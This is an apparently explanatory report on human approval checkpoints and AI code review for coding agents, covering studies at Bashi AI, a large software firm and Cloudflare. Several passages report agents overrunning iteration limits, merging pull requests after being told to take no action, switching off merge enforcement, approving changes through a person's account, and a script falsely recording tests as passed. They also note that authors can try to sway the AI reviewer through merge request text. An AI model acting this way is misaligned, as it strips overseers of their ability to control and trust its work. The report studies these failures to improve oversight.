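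No CodeScribe pass exceeded its limit, which was almost guaranteed because the program itself stops at 30 iterations. In the Claude Code loops, the writing agent often ran past the limit of 30 and once reached 67. The Claude Code result is more informative because it shows that the prompt alone often failed to enforce the limit.

The comparison is imperfect because the two setups also differed in the underlying agent and in access to the command line, which was unrestricted in Claude Code. CodeScribe showed its agents the iteration number and remaining budget at every step, while the Claude Code agent probably had to keep count itself, so some of the overruns may have been counting errors. When they ran on Opus 5, both loops finished similar numbers of files, with 12 to 15 for CodeScribe and 13 or 15 for Claude Code. The enforced limits lowered the cost per file to about $1, compared with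 $1.18 and $1.88 for Claude Code.

Dhruv and colleagues also built an approval checkpoint. The agents translate files in groups of about five and run a script before starting a new group. The script rejects the new group if three finished groups are waiting for a person's approval, or if any waiting group contains a file that failed its tests. This keeps the agents from getting far ahead of their human reviewers without requiring a response after every group. Only people may write in the approvals file.

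Even here, some of the control rests on instructions. The agents have to run the script themselves, and in the Claude Code runs only an instruction in the prompt protected the approvals file. CodeScribe's loop also ends without a final review if the writing agent reports that the work is complete. Enforcement can't improve a weak test. On one file, the specification left a design choice open, and different runs produced two incompatible versions that both passed every test.

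In a more controlled comparison at Columbia University, Ma, Wang and colleagues (*ZORO*, 2026) gave the coding agent Cline, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine programming tasks under four conditions. In the baseline, the project's rules were in an instruction file. In the full version, their system attached the relevant rules to each step of the plan, and a command-line tool marked a step complete only after the agent had submitted evidence for each rule. Two software engineers independently judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

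The agent followed 51 percent of the rules in the baseline and 80 percent in the full version. It followed 68 percent when the rules were attached to the plan but no evidence was demanded, so more than half of the gain came from better-placed instructions. Compliance rose most for process rules, such as asking the user before a destructive action, where it went from 35 to 87 percent. Process rules are the ones that matter for approval checkpoints, and Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, likewise found that instruction files work less well for process guidance than for coding conventions. Ma and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, on two applications of their own. The full version also used about four times as many tokens. The agent wrote its own evidence, so the tool could confirm that evidence existed but not that it was sound.

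Software that blocks an action outright doesn't need evidence from the agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a filter between coding agents and a mock service. The agents attempted forbidden requests in only 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked them all. A scripting error prevented Dhuri from testing whether written rules would have reduced the attempts.

Written rules seem to be weakest when they tell an agent to leave a step to a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on open-source projects with written policies about AI contributions. On projects whose policies reserve a critical step for a human, no agent complied in any of its nine or ten unaided runs. Much of this was probably ignorance, because the agents rarely opened the policy files. But when the researchers told each agent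 which rule it had broken and asked it to fix the submission, only one of the four handed the step over, in three of nine runs. In 90 to 100 percent of cases, the same kind of message got agents to run checks they had skipped. The samples are small and the models are older than those in Abdo and Brom's audit. Even so, a team that needs a person to take a particular step should use software to prevent the agent from taking it.

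## A fintech startup: whose approval was on record

Software can block a merge that nobody has approved, but it usually identifies the approver by account, and a coding agent may be using that account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. The team of three merged 786 pull requests, and Manji linked 657 of them to coding agents, from explicit markers or by inference.

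From 3 October, GitHub enforced a rule that someone other than the author must approve each merge into the main branch, the shared version of the code. Over the next two weeks, the team made 263 merges, not counting routine updates by a bot. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji.

### What a SOC 2 auditor looks for

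Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, so it would have to show these approvals to an outside auditor. SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and, optionally, over areas such as privacy. According to Pierce's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (2026), no law requires a SOC 2 report, but banks and other large customers often demand one before they share data with a supplier. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

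The SOC 2 criterion on software changes, which Kirkpatrick (2019) quotes in *SOC 2 Academy*, calls for a company to authorize, test and approve changes, among other steps, but each company designs its own controls. According to Pierce, auditors look for pull request approvals and test a sample of the changes that reached production, the live system that customers use. Wolf & Company stresses in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. At Bashi AI, the evidence for that separation was a GitHub account name.

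### One merge, passing and failing

Manji wrote a script that checked the stored records of every merge for the same property. Someone other than the author must have approved the change, and the required automated check must have passed. Both must have happened before the merge and refer to the exact revision that was merged. A revision is one saved version of the code, with an identifier that works like the fingerprints described earlier.

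Suppose Sam, a developer at the online shop, has an agent open the pull request for the expiring reset link. The agent uploads revision 3b9d at 10:00, and the tests pass on it at 10:06. Dana approves it at 10:20 and Sam merges it at 10:25, so this merge has the property.

Now suppose that at 10:22 the agent adds a line that copies every reset link into a log file to help with debugging, which brings the pull request to revision c417. Anyone who can read the log could use a fresh link to take over a customer's account. The tests pass on c417 at 10:24 because none of them checks the log, and Sam merges it at 10:25. Dana isn't the author and her approval came before the merge, but she approved 3b9d, not c417, so the merge fails. It still fails if she approves c417 at 11:00, because customers' links were already exposed by then.

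The property depends on which account gave the approval. If an agent had approved 3b9d through Dana's account while she was at lunch, the first merge would still have passed.

### Where the property held

| Period and destination | Merges | Merges with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, before the rule applied to everyone | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, from 28 September | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
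| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

The table excludes 63 merges from the bot that updates the product's dependencies. During setup, the required check had passed in time for 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 had no prior approval from a non-author and another 22 had one only for an older revision.

During the transition, agents switched enforcement off for some merges, and a script falsely recorded four merges as passing their tests. Of the 18 merges without the property, 14 were approved afterwards and four never were. Most took place under a recorded emergency change. The *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) call for a company to have a process for approving urgent changes, and Manji thinks an auditor would treat a late approval under such a process differently from a missing one.

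After enforcement began, the rule worked wherever it applied, but it didn't cover the team's working branches, where developers and agents assemble changes before they reach main. An agent once merged seven related pull requests there in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval was for an older revision, and the required check hadn't yet run on the new one. All six later passed, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it entered main. This was a reasonable place for the checkpoint, but the engineer had to judge 1,325 changed lines across 56 files as a whole, and GitHub doesn't show how closely they looked.

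Tying approvals to exact revisions created extra work. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on protected branches because the code had changed, affecting about a quarter of the pull requests. Reviewers approved all but one of these pull requests again before the merge. One engineer said that approving again took almost no effort when the change was the same, but in 26 of the dismissals someone had added new commits, which needed reading.

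### Did the lead delegate his approvals?

Manji writes that he made the decision behind some of the approvals and an agent session passed it on. He left others to sessions that he had told to review the change adversarially. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub stores both kinds in the same form. The session transcripts show that agents submitted every approval his account gave on a colleague's pull request, but they don't show whether he had read the code.

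The two kinds of approval should have different names. If Dana reads a change, decides to accept it and tells an agent to submit the approval, the decision is still hers, and this is a human approval. If she tells the agent to review the change and approve it if it looks sound, she has authorized the arrangement and is responsible for it, but she hasn't judged the change, so this is an AI review under a person's name. Nobody can now sort the 71 approvals into these two groups, so it would be wrong to say that people decided all of them or none of them. A check like AI-DLC's, which refuses an approval unless a person has typed something since the checkpoint opened, would have reduced the uncertainty a little.

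In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it. In those cases, an agent built the change and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work, and an auditor would probably have interpreted the record the same way. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where an auditor would draw a sample.

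SOC 2 has no fixed list of required controls, so a company might be able to argue that an AI review is good enough for some changes. It would have to say so openly, and the auditor might disagree. Manji plans to disclose the approvals that agents submitted in the system description that the auditor receives.

The same ambiguity affects research on public projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classified 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools and concluded that people kept the final authority to merge. Automation had authorized only 54 merges, or 0.24 percent. Chung and Hassan warn that the way a merge is carried out may not reflect who decided to make it. If agents on those projects also worked through people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI, some of the merges attributed to people were made by agents.

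### What the engineers' approvals rested on

The other 192 merges into main had a valid approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, and 185 of those were pull requests that Manji's agent sessions had opened. He couldn't check who submitted the approvals because he had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he asked the engineers.

One engineer described using review agents that read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, decides whether to block the change, and reads the review before it goes out. This engineer answered 3 out of 5 when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, and the other engineer answered 4. An approval from the first engineer therefore means a person checked what the agents found and accepted the change, so a fault the agents missed could get past the engineer as well.

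Both engineers said that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated check. The author fixed it before the merge. This evidence comes from two people answering their manager's questions, but their examples are specific, and Manji could trace some of them in the records.

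In another of those examples, the engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both reviews as full approvals, and the pull requests were merged through Manji's account before the figure was fixed. To stop the merge, the engineer needed to request changes and withhold approval until the fix arrived. Reviewers requested changes on 12 of 442 pull requests before the rule applied to everyone, and on 18 of 344 afterward.

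### One firm, described by its technical lead

Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. He acknowledges all of this, and shortly before an audit he published results that embarrass his own team, which makes it harder to suspect him of hiding the worst. The counts of approvals and merges come from GitHub's records and are the study's most reliable evidence. The account of who switched enforcement off is less reliable because it relies on transcripts and on a change log that agents helped write. Outsiders can't check the counts or the account against the original records, which are private, though Manji intends to release the analysis scripts and summary tables.

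The enforced period lasted only two weeks at one company with three people and one repository, so the 27 percent doesn't indicate how often agents approve work elsewhere. Manji counted approvals but not errors, so the study can't show whether the 71 merges contained more errors than the rest. It does show that even when a merge rule is followed every time, it can be unclear whether a second person made the decision.

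### What Manji would change

His first recommendation is to record who decided separately from which account acted. Agents would get their own accounts, and only people would hold the credentials that can give a valid approval. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub any account with permission to open a pull request can also submit reviews. The rule that counts approvals has to accept only those from a list of named people. Agents could still comment and review, as GitHub's Copilot reviewer does by default.

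The change would take more of Manji's time. Agents submitted 88 approvals on the engineers' pull requests through his account in less than three weeks. He would have to give such approvals himself, through a login no agent can use, or pass them to another person.

The second recommendation is to give agents credentials that cannot change the controls that bind them. At Bashi AI, the account that let an agent approve a change could also suspend the approval rule, and written instructions were a poor substitute for removing that power. In August, Manji's team told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, and the other 35 were only text.

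Manji also advises teams to check the evidence at the point where code is integrated. A team should decide whether its rule covers every merge, entry to main or release to production, and then report the results for each branch separately. If Bashi AI had reported a single rate for the enforced period, it would have been 267 of 273, or about 98 percent, which would have hidden that all six failures were on branches the rule didn't cover.

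Most of these proposals are untested. Three days after the study period ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using Manji's account, and the working branches were still unprotected. Manji plans to give the agents their own identities before the auditor tests the company's controls.

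## Human review at a firm told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed software company much larger than Bashi AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, compared with three people and twelve weeks of records at Bashi AI.

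The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported these percentages, which come from this paper, as research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

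### How much of the increase came from AI

A simple before-and-after comparison could attribute changes to AI that had other causes, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Usage logs showed that developers started using the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code in different months. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting, while coworkers who haven't started go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose 30 percent and the coworkers' rose 10 percent without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18 percent (1.30 divided by 1.10).

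This comparison is valid only if, without AI, the developer's output would have changed in the same way as those colleagues' output. Output was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports the assumption. But developers weren't randomly assigned a starting month, and some may have begun using AI and working harder at the same time.

Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. The main estimate is that AI had raised users' output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that weren't statistically significant at the five percent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI therefore probably doesn't explain the whole doubling. The cause matters less for review, since someone has to check the extra code either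 way.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

### More human reviews and far more unreviewed changes

People reviewed about 1.6 times as many pull requests per developer as before, even though the share they reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, because output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level (2.09 × 0.68 / 0.89 ≈ 1.6). The table shows this calculation for an average developer's month, assuming that the starting percentages describe early 2025.

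| Pull requests per active developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| With at least one human review | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.6 |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| With no human review | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.1 |

Nearly all of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add, but reviewers probably had less time for each change, because the company's pull requests had grown 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times.

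Reviews with comments also got slower. Before the surge, 90 percent of the pull requests that received such a review were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish 90 percent peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

The 84 percent figure for AI review is the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed. It doesn't measure what share of defects the AI caught or how often a finding delayed a merge.

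Open-source projects show a similar but less even decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Review coverage was especially low among a group called "fleet operators", where it fell from about half of pull requests in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so they can't explain the whole difference between this group and the others.

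### What a flat revert rate can and cannot show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality, because lenient reviewers can keep it high by approving worse code.

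The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is better evidence, and it declined slightly. If the company had started shipping many changes that quickly broke its product, developers would probably have reverted more changes.

But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. If the online shop merges the line that copies every reset link into a log file, customers can still reset their passwords, so nobody complains and the revert rate stays flat until someone reads the log. With fewer people reading the code, such a fault could go unnoticed for longer.

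Rising output can also hide an increase in reverts. Reverts often undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes to undo, so dividing reverts by the current month's larger total makes the rate look lower. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level at April 2026 usage, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, which could mean that developers were repairing old faults or that AI was introducing new ones. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to tell which, so they looked at what developers did in the week after merging an AI-authored change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work. This check misses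 fixes made by other developers and faults that take months to surface.

A company-wide revert rate also doesn't compare changes that people reviewed with changes that only an AI reviewed, so it doesn't show whether the AI reviewers caught what human reviewers would have caught. The firm had unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, which favor AI, so results may be worse in older codebases.

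### How people respond to frequent permission requests

Coding agents ask for permission to act far more often than developers open pull requests. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive.

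An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the researchers put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated replacement for the prompts that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the drop over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

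Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans before answering, though it doesn't measure the share of flawed plans they catch, since a user may reject a plan only because they want something else. It also modestly supports putting approvals between phases.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this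 as users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. That works when a mistake unfolds slowly, but it doesn't help once the agent has deleted a database.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 61 percent of those who closely review most or all generated code often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that people trust the agent.

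### The case for fewer checkpoints, placed by risk

A team with limited attention for review should spend it on the actions and changes that could do the most damage. OpenAI (2026) follows this principle with its own coding agents, which work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and which websites they can reach. Everyday actions inside the sandbox need no approval, while riskier ones require review. Anthropic's version of this approach cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

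OpenAI also uses a second agent to review requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer agent approved 713 of the other 720. It denied seven, and after four of these denials the coding agent found a safer way to continue. That left a person with three requests to deal with instead of 720, and a person is much more likely to read three properly. However, no person saw the 713 approved actions before they ran.

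Some developers already divide their work this way. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he uses automatic approval for all his coding but returns to manual approval for work that touches other teams. This is a customer story from the vendor, but the division is sensible because his mistakes in that work would affect those teams.

For pull requests, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which ones can merge without human review. Otherwise, the changes that go unread may be those that arrive when reviewers are busiest. They also recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside the target for output, and tracking which code people no longer read.

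The right frequency also depends on the project. A developer writing in Thoughtworks' *How to implement effective review gates for AI-assisted development* built a small software library with checkpoints after every test and every milestone. The developer found the frequent checkpoints worthwhile for new code, where an early misunderstanding can affect all later work, but thinks a team could reasonably skip them in a mature codebase. The developer also acknowledges that checkpoints work less well when the reviewer is tired.

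### When a low-risk label is wrong

Risk-based checkpoints require someone to sort actions and changes before anyone has examined them closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, a person was asked to approve a command without a clear view of what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Broad approval rules create the same problem. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and Anthropic says many of these rules effectively allow any command.

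AI classifiers check more than the command's name, but they make mistakes too. OpenAI's reviewer agent denied 90.3 percent of invented requests in which an agent overstepped its task. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

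Exemptions at different stages can also combine to leave a change unreviewed. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that developers can review those edits later. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no person reviewed about a third of pull requests by the end. If a team also exempts small pull requests from human review, an edit like the shop's change from thirty minutes to one day can reach customers without anyone having seen it.

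A team can reduce this risk by labelling changes by what they can affect rather than by how many lines they contain. Anything that touches passwords would then need a person's approval. People could also review a random sample of the changes labelled low-risk. At 14 unreviewed pull requests per developer per month, checking one in ten would add one or two reviews per developer each month.

Random sampling can show that a "low-risk" label is often wrong, but it is poor at finding rare, serious faults. If one in a thousand changes labeled low-risk contains a serious fault, a random sample of 300 will include none of the faulty changes about three times in four. Where a single fault could do severe harm, a person still has to review every change.

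## Cloudflare: AI reviewers that can block a merge

At Cloudflare, a serious finding by an AI reviewer is supposed to stop the merge. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialist agents review a change and a coordinator agent turns their findings into a single verdict.

Cloudflare keeps its code on GitLab, a platform similar to GitHub that calls pull requests merge requests. Engineers often waited hours for a first review, and the queue was growing. Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia report in *The AI engineering stack we built internally* that weekly merge requests rose from about 5,600 to more than 8,700 as engineers adopted AI tools.

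### One merge request, from trigger to verdict

Suppose the online shop uses the same system, and Sam's agent opens a merge request for the expiring reset link. The request includes the line that copies every link into a log file. Opening it starts an automated job, and an ordinary program first assigns the change to a risk tier. A change of up to ten lines is normally rated trivial and goes to the coordinator and one general reviewer. A change of up to 100 lines gets a few specialists, and a larger one gets the full set.

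Any change to a security-sensitive file gets the full review, however small it is. But the program recognizes these files by their paths, such as being in a folder called "auth". If the shop kept its thirty-minute limit in a general settings file, changing it to one day would probably count as trivial.

The program also removes files that would distract the reviewers, including lock files, which list the exact version of every outside component the project uses. But a lock file is one of the places where a switch to a compromised component would show up.

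The coordinator then starts the specialists, which work in parallel in separate sessions. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's engineering standards, and whether the project's instructions for AI agents are up to date. Each can search the rest of the code as well as the changed lines. The security reviewer's prompt limits it to problems that are exploitable or concretely dangerous, and excludes theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers such lists of what not to flag the most valuable part of the prompts. An early version with one general prompt produced vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that did not exist.

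The specialists label each finding as critical (it will cause an outage or someone could exploit it), a warning (a measurable regression or concrete risk) or a suggestion. For the shop, the security and code quality reviewers might both report the log line. The coordinator keeps one copy, drops findings it considers speculative or wrong, and reads the source code when it isn't sure, then picks a verdict.

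| Findings left after the coordinator's check | Action in GitLab |
|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval by the AI reviewer |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Request changes, which blocks the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately favors approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. The severity label is therefore as important as the finding. If the coordinator treats the log line as a warning instead of a critical finding, the system approves the change even though the reviewers found the fault.

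Authors can try to influence the coordinator through the merge request's description. Cloudflare strips the tags that separate sections of the coordinator's prompt, so an author can't disguise text as a new section. But an ordinary sentence claiming that the security team has already accepted the logging would still reach the coordinator.

### Where the block is stored

The review job keeps no state between runs, so it has to store the verdict elsewhere. According to GitLab's *Updated requesting changes blocking behaviour*, a request for changes creates a record on the merge request, which stays blocked until the same reviewer approves it. Previously, someone could lift a block by removing the reviewer. The record is outside the project folder, so a coding agent can't rewrite it by editing a file, as it could with AI-DLC's state file.

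Once the AI reviewer requests changes, GitLab automatically blocks the merge. Whether the reviewer requests changes seems to depend on the coordinator following its instructions, because the coordinator decides which findings to keep and how severe they are.

When Sam's agent deletes the log line and uploads a new version, the job runs again. The coordinator receives its previous review and a list of its earlier comments, showing which ones people have resolved. The coordinator leaves out findings that the new version fixes, and the system closes those comment threads. It must repeat unfixed findings to keep their threads open. If nothing serious remains, the coordinator approves the change and GitLab lifts the block.

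### Three ways around a block

An engineer who needs to ship an urgent fix can ask a human reviewer to comment "break glass", and the system then forces an approval regardless of what the AI found. The system looks for this comment before the review starts, so the override works even when the AI models are unavailable. Cloudflare records each use but doesn't explain how it confirms that a person wrote the comment. At Bashi AI, an agent could have written such a comment through the technical lead's account.

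GitLab has its own bypass, described in its *Merge request reviews*. Anyone with permission to merge can override an unavailable reviewer's request for changes, and the merge request then displays a warning that someone did so. Cloudflare doesn't say whether it allows this.

The least conspicuous way past a block is to reply to the finding. If a developer answers "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the AI treats the finding as resolved. If the developer answers "I disagree", the coordinator reads the argument and either closes the thread or argues back. This is sensible for warnings, since the developer often knows something the reviewer doesn't. But Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings. If there is none, Sam could clear the block on the log line by replying "won't fix", and the count of break-glass overrides wouldn't include it. The shop would be safer if developers couldn't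 dismiss critical findings on their own changes.

### When a model fails or runs out of time

Each specialist has five minutes, except the code quality reviewer, which has ten because it reads more files. The whole group has 25 minutes. The system ends any session that produces no output for 60 seconds. If a model's provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model from the same family, such as from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6, and tests the original again after two minutes. It doesn't switch for problems that would also affect another model, such as wrong login details. It can also replace a failed coordinator, and engineers can turn off an entire provider within about five seconds.

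Cloudflare doesn't say whether a change can merge if all of this fails and the review ends without a verdict. On a first review, the AI reviewer wouldn't have requested changes yet, so nothing would block the merge unless the project required the review job to succeed or the AI reviewer to approve. Cloudflare says the break-glass override also protects engineers from outages at model providers, so failed reviews probably do hold up some merges.

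If a repeat review fails to complete, the earlier verdict probably stands. An existing block would stay in place, which is safe. Unless the project cancels approvals when the code changes, an earlier approval might also stay in place, and new code could merge because the AI had approved the old version.

A partial failure would be harder to notice. The time limits exist partly to keep one slow specialist from holding up the others, so the coordinator can presumably reach a verdict without it. If the security reviewer timed out on the shop's change and the others missed the log line, the coordinator might approve the change. A program could prevent this by blocking approval until every required specialist had returned a result, but Cloudflare doesn't describe such a rule.

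If a company with thousands of merge requests a week blocked every merge whose review failed to complete, an outage at one AI provider could stop all of them, including urgent repairs. A reasonable compromise would be to let low-risk changes through and hold the rest for a person to review.

### A month of reviews

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests, or 2.7 per merge request. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and 99 percent finished within about ten and a half minutes. A review cost $1.19 on average, or about $3.25 per merge request and $156,000 for the month. The real cost is somewhat higher, because Cloudflare runs the Kimi K2.5 model on its own platform and counts it as free.

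| Reviewer | Critical | Warnings | Suggestions | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 | 8.6% |
| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 | 4.0% |
| Engineering standards | 224 | 4,411 | 5,019 | 2.3% |
| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 5,032 | 9,518 | 0.4% |
| Release | 19 | 321 | 405 | 2.6% |
| Instructions for AI agents | 18 | 2,675 | 4,185 | 0.3% |

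In Cloudflare's figures, the code quality reviewer's share of critical findings was more than twice the security reviewer's, although Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share. The rows add up to 145,207 findings, but Cloudflare gives a total of 159,103. The difference might come from the general reviewer for trivial changes, which has no row.

All of these numbers measure activity, speed or cost. A model decides which findings are labeled critical, and those findings may be wrong. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy", but it publishes neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. Cloudflare could estimate the false-alarm rate by having engineers judge a random sample of findings. The catch rate is harder to measure, because someone would have to plant faults or trace later incidents back to changes the AI had approved.

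The number of overrides is the closest thing to a measure of accuracy. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, which Cloudflare reports as 0.6 percent of merge requests. But most merge requests probably weren't blocked, so it would be more useful to know the percentage of blocked requests that were overridden. Cloudflare doesn't say how many were blocked. If it were 2,000, for example, the override rate would be about 14 percent. Even that rate would be only a rough guide to false alarms, because some engineers override correct findings in an emergency and others change good code because it's quicker than arguing.

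In the talk *Cloudflare's path from assisted coding to delegated engineering*, Bhatia (2026), one of the company's engineering directors, acknowledges that request and token counts measure usage, but that the safe flow of changes is harder to measure.

### The strongest model judges the findings

Cloudflare reserves its most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the coordinator. The code quality, security and performance reviewers use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are cheaper and faster. Kimi K2.5 handles text-heavy work such as documentation. For trivial changes, even the coordinator uses Sonnet. Thakur and colleagues instead report that the strongest models handle security-sensitive and architecturally complex reviews. Cloudflare can change the assignments at any time, so both descriptions may have been accurate when written.

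Cloudflare argues that the coordinator has the hardest job because it must compare the output of up to seven reviewers, remove false positives and make the final decision. The top-tier models account for about half the total cost. Cloudflare's choice of models is more deliberate than AI-DLC's default of cheaper reviewers, but Cloudflare offers no experiment to support it.

There is a good argument for giving the best model to a specialist instead of the coordinator. The specialist has to notice one bad log line in the whole change, while the coordinator only has to check a line that a specialist has already reported. If no specialist reports the line, the coordinator will catch it only if it happens to notice it while checking something else. A stronger coordinator should therefore reduce false alarms more than it raises the catch rate, so a team worried about missed security faults might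 do better to put its best model in the security reviewer.

However, some findings are hard to judge even when the specialist points to the right line. A specialist might report that the code doesn't check a customer's input, and the coordinator would have to check whether another part of the program already does. A weak coordinator could dismiss a real fault, and no later step in the review would catch it. Cloudflare could test this by giving the same specialist reports to Opus and Sonnet and having engineers judge the findings each one drops.

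None of this compares the reviewers with the model that wrote the code. Cloudflare's engineers use several coding tools and models, and the published figures don't separate changes written by people from those written by AI.

### Standards that start as advice

In a later update, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann explains that a newly approved standard produces only recommendations. It can block a merge only after Cloudflare separately promotes it to "enforced", and even then only through requirements that use the word MUST. Starting with recommendations gives teams time to adapt, and it would also let Cloudflare find out how often the AI misapplies a rule before the rule can block changes.

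The AI reviewer has flagged almost 230,000 violations of these standards, and about 16,000 of them, or 7 percent, caused it to withhold approval. Reimann also describes the 16,000 as blocked merges, but one merge request can contain several violations, and withholding approval doesn't necessarily block the merge.

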